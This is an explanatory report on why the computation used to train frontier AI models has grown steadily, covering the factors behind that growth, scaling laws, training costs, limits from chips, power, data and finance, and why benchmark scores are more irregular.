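Developers can increase training computation by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors, using models released since 2018 that were in the top 10 by training computation.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth |
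|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.228 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.185 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.149 | 27% |
| All three multiplied | 3.65× | | 0.562 | |

The growth rates multiply, so a run that uses 1.69 times as many chips, each 1.41 times as fast, and lasts 1.53 times as long performs 3.65 times as many operations. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the number of chips, that is 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

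The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17 that Epoch AI found when it fitted a trend directly to training computation. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the length of the run for another. Among models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

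Utilisation is a possible fourth factor. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, in which utilisation grew by a factof about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2. It would account for about 7% of the growth in training computation, but Epoch AI left it out of the main calculation. Each factor's share also depends on which models are included. Among the top 5, the number of chips accounts for about 48% of growth.

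Nearly three-quarters of the growth in training computation since 2018 came from developers using more chips and running them for longer, rather than from chip makers producing faster chips. This fits Epoch AI's broader finding that most growth since 2010 came from higher spending. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop contributing to growth.

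### What training costs

Chip-hours have grown about 2.6 times a year, which is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in run length. Training costs have risen at a similar rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 45 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each in the top 10 at its release. Because developers can reuse chips, the estimates counted only the value the hardware lost during each run, plus electricity. By this measure, costs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Growth was 2.6 times a year when the estimates used the price of renting chips instead. An hour on a leading chip therefore seems to have cost about the same throughout, even though the chips were getting faster.

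GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, at $40 million. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, so a developer without a cloud provider or other uses for the chips would have needed far more than $40 million. Neither figure includes researchers' pay. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, including GPT-4, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full cost of development.

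Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than Cottier and colleagues estimated. Spending growth may have sped up since 2023, but the choice of models could also explain part of the difference. Cottier and colleagues had to guess the cost of Google's own chips, because Google did not sell them at the time. Excluding the models trained on those chips raises their estimate to 2.9-fold a year, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.8.

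Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, so spending 3.5 times as much as the year before buys about 5.2 times as much computation. That is close to the fivefold annual growth for the top 5 language models.

Company accounts show much larger sums. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company expects to spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These totals cover experiments and running models for customers as well as training.

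### What ten times more computation buys

Developers can predict fairly precisely how extra training computation will change a model's pretraining loss. When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every possible token a probability. The loss for that prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of about 2.

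A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of data and training computation. The best-known early version comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a power law in training computation, *C*:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

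Here C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The formula assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for the amount of computation available. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

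The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that loss eventually falls to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss will always remain. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but said the trend must eventually level off.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and separated the effects of size and data. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

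L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- *L* is the pretraining loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A* / *N*^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- *B* / *D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
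- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks.

The last two terms are the reducible loss, the part that more computation can remove. Training computation is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They attributed their disagreement with the 2020 advice partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was.

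Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It was more than four times larger than any model used in the fit, so the advice had held well beyond the range of the data behind it.

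#### The correction

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong, although their main advice was right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data for 240 of the runs from the colours of points in a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.693 | 1.817 |
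| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The program that searched for the best constants in 2022 stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. They later confirmed this. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the data term about 13% too large for a typical data set.

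The error went unnoticed for two years despite signs of it. The published constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected constants give about 20. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

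#### A worked example

To show what the corrected formula implies, the table starts with Chinchilla and multiplies its training computation by 10 and then by 100, splitting each increase equally between parameters and tokens.

| | Chinchilla | 10× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
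| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.082 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage because, when a developer divides the budget well, both kinds of extra loss shrink in proportion to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)). The exponent is −0.178 with the corrected constants, which gives a 34% cut, and −0.155 with the original ones, which gives a 30% cut.

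Total loss falls much less, by only 2.7% in the first step, because most of it is the floor that no amount of training can remove. The absolute gains also shrink, from 0.053 for the first tenfold increase to 0.035 for the second, which costs ten times as much. The reduction in loss per dollar therefore falls steeply, and developers will keep paying only if small improvements in prediction are worth a lot in practice.

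#### How far to trust the formula

The advice to scale model size and training data together has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in a range of ways and confirmed its guidance. Predictions of the loss itself are less reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in the formula, training set-up and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results.

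A close fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with a newer one that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. On one full set of training runs, both fit almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.995 for the older formula and 0.998 for the newer. When fitted to a restricted subset of the runs, the older formula still had an R² of 0.954, but its errors on the most distant runs were about six times as large as the newer formula's. Developers often make a similar kind of forecast when they fit a formula to small runs and use it to plan a far larger one.

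### Why developers keep paying

Lower loss matters to a company only if it leads to a model that people will pay for, and so far it has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at a yearly rate of more than $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year before. Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its share. The paper also describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computation, which makes AI better.

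But much of the money arrived before the revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before revenue surged in 2026. Lenders were betting on future growth, but they wanted protection. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of the chips it helps make, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that had no protection and would be repaid last.

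### Explanations for the steadiness

A good reason to spend more explains why training computation grows, but not why it grows by a similar factor each year. It could just as easily have stalled for three years and then jumped a hundredfold. Growth has been only approximately steady, since it slowed among the largest models around 2018 and the record for training computation has recently fallen behind the trend. But growth of roughly four to five times a year for more than a decade still needs explaining.

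#### Predictable returns

Scaling laws might keep growth steady by removing reasons to stop or to leap ahead. Under these laws, more computation improves performance gradually, with no point at which the gains suddenly jump or stop. A developer can also estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it, which makes a costly failure less likely.

Good evidence shows that loss falls predictably as computation grows, but the idea that this produces a steady growth rate is conjecture. The formula relates loss to computation, not to time, so it is equally compatible with growth of twofold or twentyfold a year. Moreover, training computation was already growing about fourfold a year in the early 2010s, long before Kaplan and colleagues published their law. Developers may have had an informal sense that bigger models worked better, but they didn't have a formula to plan with.

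OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 after researchers found they could improve models more cheaply through post-training. Predictable returns can therefore support steady growth in training computation only while pretraining remains the best use of developers' money.

#### Competition

Companies treat computation as a competitive advantage. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over ten years to secure up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. A week earlier, OpenAI had told investors that its capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI.

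If rivals match each other's investments, the computation used to train their largest models should grow at similar rates, and it has. Epoch AI found that it grew about five times a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and seven times at Meta, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. But companies that buy similar chips and raise money from the same investors might grow at similar rates even if they ignored each other.

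Competition better explains why no company drops out than why the pace of growth stays constant. Growth can speed up as each company tries to outspend the others, or one company can pull far ahead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. None of the studies discussed here measures whether competition makes growth steadier.

#### Commitments made years ahead

The best-documented explanation is that developers can't change their plans quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that the computation available for a training run is "often known in advance", because it depends on how many chips a company has and how long it can spare them. The number of chips depends on orders and construction that began much earlier. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

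Anthropic's contracts show how many years ahead these decisions extend. Its agreement for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips commits it to a five-year lease, and lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The initial building lease at one of the sites that will house the chips runs for ten years. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that by autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computation and infrastructure. OpenAI also rents chips mostly on long-term contracts, so they stay in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

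When growth is this fast, a large stock of existing chips does little to smooth out changes in new purchases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so about three-quarters of the capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If OpenAI had added 20% less that year, its total would have been 15% lower. Any smoothing therefore has to come mainly from the schedule of new deliveries.

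Companies can also buy computation outside that schedule. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought so much on short-term contracts that it went from an operating profit to an operating loss. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals, so long-term contracts limit how much a company spends but don't fully determine it.

A steady supply of chips wouldn't guarantee steadily growing training runs either. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on computation in 2024, so the company could have made one run much larger or smaller. OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, yet GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Most of the detailed evidence about contracts comes from 2025 and 2026, when the record for training computation was falling behind the trend. That evidence does little to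 explain why growth was steady in the 2010s, when training runs were small enough that nobody needed to build a data centre for them.

#### Several factors averaging out

Training computation is the product of several quantities, and slow growth in one may be offset by fast growth in another. Suppose the yearly growth of each of the three main factors, measured in logarithms, typically differs from its own average by 30%. If the three vary independently, total growth typically differs from its average by only about 18%. This offsetting would reduce the irregularity by about two-fifths, which helps but is not enough to make three erratic trends produce a smooth one.

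Developers could also deliberately make up for a shortfall in one factor by increasing another. If faster chips arrive late, a developer can use more of the old ones or train for longer. That would make total computation steadier than if the factors varied independently. But a surge of investment could lengthen runs and increase the number of chips at the same time, which would make the total less steady.

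Recent hardware trends hint that something compensates for uneven growth in chip performance and sales. Chip performance per dollar barely improved from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew by about 70% a year. Yet the record for training computation stayed close to the trend from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025. Leading developers use less than half of the world's AI chips, so they could expand faster than the total supply when they needed to.

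A few record-setting models are not enough to show that variations in the factors offset one another. The ranges in Epoch AI's decomposition describe uncertainty about each factor's long-run growth rate. They don't show how much the factors vary from year to year or whether they move together. The idea that the variations average out remains a plausible conjecture, which a year-by-year decomposition could test.

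#### Catching up before 2018

The long trend may also combine two periods of growth with different causes. Epoch AI suggests that between 2010 and 2018, researchers were catching up with existing hardware, since their early experiments had used far less computation than was available. Once deep learning was shown to work better at larger scale, they could increase computation quickly by moving from small groups of chips to bigger ones. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed.

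Training costs are consistent with this explanation. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2017 cost about $600,000, which a large technology company could easily have multiplied many times. But Epoch AI says it isn't confident in the explanation, and the low costs show only that companies could afford faster growth. If catching up did drive the early growth, it couldn't be repeated once training runs had reached the limits of existing hardware, and the similar growth rates before and after 2018 would be partly a coincidence.

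## Can training computation keep growing at this rate?

Longer training runs, more chips and faster chips have produced the growth since 2018. The trend can continue only if these three factors together keep multiplying training computation by four or five every year. Run length will probably stop contributing first.

### Why very long runs don't pay

Epoch AI found from 38 models that training runs for language models in the top 5 by training computation have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A developer could let a run continue for years, but chips and training methods improve in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can finish on the same day with a better model.

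Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and must decide when to buy chips and start. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* that ends at the deadline achieves an amount proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

A longer run has more time to compute, which raises the first factor, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods, which lowers the second. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI currently estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, and that better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given performance threefold a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, so *g* is 1.40 and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

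| Length of run | Result at the deadline, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The limit is soft, since a twelve-month run loses only 6%. It is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months from Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit could be lower if developers add new chips during a run but can't change the training method, a case Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. With the newer growth rates and budgets that rise 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, their formula for that case gives a limit of six to seven months.

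OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, shows how much developers can gain by starting a training run later. OpenAI kept improving its code and methods while it trained the program, then trained a new version from scratch with the final set-up. According to a comment on *The longest training run*, the new version needed only 20% as much training as the original to beat it in 98% of games.

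But developers don't seem to choose run lengths by this calculation. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* examined 95 runs and found that the average one used a chip model released two and a half years earlier, though the formula assumes developers buy the best chips available. The longest run lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the proposed limits, but the data gave little support to the reasoning behind them. A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold. Competition may keep runs shorter than the formula suggests.

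If training runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, growth in computation falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers would have to add chips faster to stay on the trend.

### The supply of chips

The computing power added by chip sales grows only about 2.5 times each year. If the computation used in the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year, that run's share of the new supply would have to double every year.

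The largest training runs still need only a small share of the AI chips sold each year. At 35% utilisation, GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the equivalent of about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months. According to Epoch AI, the total AI computing power sold worldwide tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. About 13 million of those were therefore sold that year, and GPT-6 Astra would have needed 2.6% of them. If that share doubled every year, the record run of September 2029 would need 21% of the chips sold in the previous year. By comparison, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating capacity for all purposes at the end of 2025. By September 2032, the record run would need more chips than were sold worldwide in the previous year. Extending runs from three months to 8.6 months would delay these dates by about a year and a half.

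A leading company can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world's stock. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity, and both growth rates continue. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

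Specialised manufacturing steps limit how fast chip makers can raise output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the limit on production in 2025 to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, rather than to the processors themselves. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Output can also jump, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that industry-wide growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

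### Power and construction

Large training runs also need data centres to house the chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could host a record run in 2028 are already planned or under construction. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, slower than the growth of the largest runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled only every ten months. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

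The largest data centers have more computing capacity than any published training run has needed. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it could have matched GPT-6 Astra's training computation in about two months. Colossus 2, now the largest site, has about four times the capacity Fairwater Atlanta had when Lee wrote.

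Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If Meta then used the whole site for one 8.6-month training run at 35% utilisation, the run would finish in September 2028 and total 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-6 Astra would require 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. Planned data centres could therefore support the recent growth rate for about two more years, but only if a company used its biggest site to train one model for most of a year.

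Developers can also spread a run across several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites exchange the resulting changes to the parameters before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* calculated that with an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connecting data centres across the United States, signal travel time would add only about a tenth of a second per batch. Transmitting all the data takes longer. With one 2024-era network switch at each connection, an exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, and the largest possible 300-day run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. More switches and fibre would raise that limit at modest cost compared with the chips. Google reportedly has already trained one model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres.

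Using several sites lets a company draw on several local electricity grids, but it doesn't create more electricity. A gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build. New transmission lines in the United States take about ten years, and by 2024 the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid had reached five years. Building power plants next to data centres avoids some of these delays. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the power supply for a large training run in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new plants.

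### The supply of text

Larger runs also need more text, and the web holds a limited amount. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed, more than 30 times as many as the largest training set known in 2024. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it would have 25 trillion parameters and need 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 80 times GPT-6 Astra's training computation. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that level in mid-2029.

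The date is very uncertain because the computation rises with the square of the amount of text. Epoch AI's estimates of the stock range from 100 trillion tokens, for existing collections, to 3,000 trillion with private data included. This thirtyfold range in text produces a 900-fold range in computation, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Developers can also train on the same text several times, or add images and video, which Epoch AI thought might allow runs ten times larger. Models can also write new training text, which works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI roughly estimates that generating enough good text for a model would take about as much computation as training the model. Reinforcement learning needs little additional web text. A shortage of text would therefore change what developers use computation for, and probably make each operation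 less useful, before it stopped them from using more.

### Money

Training costs have recently grown about 3.5-fold a year. If they kept growing at that rate from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025, the largest training run in mid-2030 would cost about $260 billion.

The companies that build most of the data centres already spend almost all the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a company generates before investment, was growing 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

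Investors have so far covered the difference. By June 2026, the same five companies had raised $255 billion in shares and debt that year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but an article in The Information argued that capital had become the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

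Both could be right over different periods. Lenders have financed the sites due to open in the next two years, but the sums needed later are far larger. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

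### Experiments and customers compete for the same chips

A company with enough chips for a record training run may have better uses for them, such as experiments or running models for users. When Epoch AI studied AI's demand for power, it was split roughly equally between training and these two uses. Demand from users has since surged. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that there wasn't enough computing power to meet it despite record investment, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which made training runs more expensive.

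Chips better suited to running AI agents may ease the shortage. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Training and serving users compete for chips in the short run, but they support each other over several years because serving users brings in the revenue that pays for training.

Experiments take most of what remains. Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI's small share for final runs was unusual by examining MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose filings show the split. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on computation for research over the year to September 2025, and Z.ai reported $216 million over the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each total with the estimated cost of the models released about a quarter later, based on each model's training computation, likely utilisation and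 a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. By this method, final runs accounted for 22.6% of the total at MiniMax, roughly twice the share at Z.ai or OpenAI.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

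Cutting experiments to make final training runs larger would sustain growth only for a while. If OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 research computation budget on final runs, the computation used in them would have grown only about tenfold, equal to seventeen months of growth at fivefold a year. OpenAI would also have had no experiments to guide the design of its next model.

Reinforcement learning also uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining, for which Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation. A company that moves chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning could easily halve the operations it records while spending the same amount.

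### How the 2024 projection has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. The projection started from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed fourfold growth a year for six years. That rate gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, slightly less than the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ used to train GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra looks well behind a trend line drawn from GPT-4 because the largest training run was already below that line by mid-2024.

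The forecast for chip supply has also been accurate so far. Epoch AI expected chip makers to produce 30% to 100% more chips each year, with each chip 44% faster than the year before. At those rates, the computing power added each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually, and it has actually grown about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest are now approaching one gigawatt, and if their power keeps doubling every ten months, they will reach five in late 2028 or early 2029.

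Epoch AI assumed that one training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips, because a leading company might own a third of them and use 80% of those for training. That looks much too high as an estimate of how companies use their chips, since GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 2% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. This doesn't contradict the projection, which described what was feasible, but companies have chosen to use a much smaller share than they could. The computation used in the largest training run would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

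### How much growth could slow

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up to the 2024 projection, argued that existing trends could continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and automated AI research as a reason growth could speed up. Since then, a surge in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has strengthened the case for continued growth in one respect, because the added revenue can pay for more factories, power plants and data centres if the surge lasts.

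*Slowdown After 2028* predicts instead that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Progress that took six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25 years. The table shows the growth rates that would follow if different inputs stopped growing.

| Condition | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
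|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 5× | 2.9 years |
| Runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it | 3.6× | 3.6 years |
| The largest run grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 5.0 years |
| Budgets stop growing and only chips improve | 1.5× | 11.5 years |

Fivefold growth looks physically possible until about 2028, since the largest sites have spare capacity. Keeping it up into the 2030s would require one company to take an ever larger share of the world's chips, or chip production to grow much faster than it has since 2024. Growth therefore seems more likely than not to slow towards 2.5-fold by the end of the decade, unless AI revenue can support spending that doubles every year.

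In the slowest case, investors merely stop increasing their spending. Developers could still train new models on the chips they had, and the stock of chips would keep growing for years. But the computation used in the largest training run would grow about 1.5-fold a year, close to the pace before 2010.

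## Why do benchmark scores trace a less regular path?

Unlike training computation, almost every benchmark score has an upper limit, such as 100% of questions answered correctly. Once the best models all score near that limit, the test no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation. Saturation makes scores irregular even when the underlying ability improves steadily.

### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

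Suppose a model's underlying ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and the logistic function converts ability into a test score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

A model with an ability of zero gets half the questions right.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points | Score if every question has four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | | 29% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 34% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 45% |
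| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 63% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 80% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 96% |

Ability improved at a constant pace, but the scores make progress look slow, then fast, then stalled. A forecaster who extended the line from years 4 and 5 would expect a score of 96% in year 6 and an impossible 119% in year 7.

In principle, anyone can undo the distortion by calculating ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which converts the score back to ability. This works well in the middle of the range but badly at the ends. In this example, scoring 52% instead of 50% corresponds to one month of progress, but 97% instead of 95% corresponds to six months. Near the top, a few lucky answers or badly written questions can therefore hide the real trend.

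Test designers can't fully avoid the problem. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard precisely measures only models near that level of difficulty. Spreading the questions over many levels covers more models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

### Floors, leaks and faulty questions

Guessing keeps many scores well above zero. With four options per question, random guessing gets about 25%. The last column of the table shows the effect, with the first year of progress adding only five points. On a 100-question test, chance typically moves a score near 30% by about five points, so that year's progress would be easy to miss.

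Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If one question in ten has a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores 90% and progress seems to stop there. A model's score can also jump without any gain in ability if the test's questions and answers appear in the text it learns from.

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. OpenAI released this set of 500 real software problems in August 2024, and it became a standard test of coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The combination is worse than either fault alone, because once most of the unsolved problems have faulty checks, a model gains mainly when its training data included the answer that the check accepts.

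Benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so researchers keep replacing them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring all historical models with one set of tests, because every benchmark is a product of its era. But when the tests change, the scores no longer form a continuous series unless someone rescores the older models.

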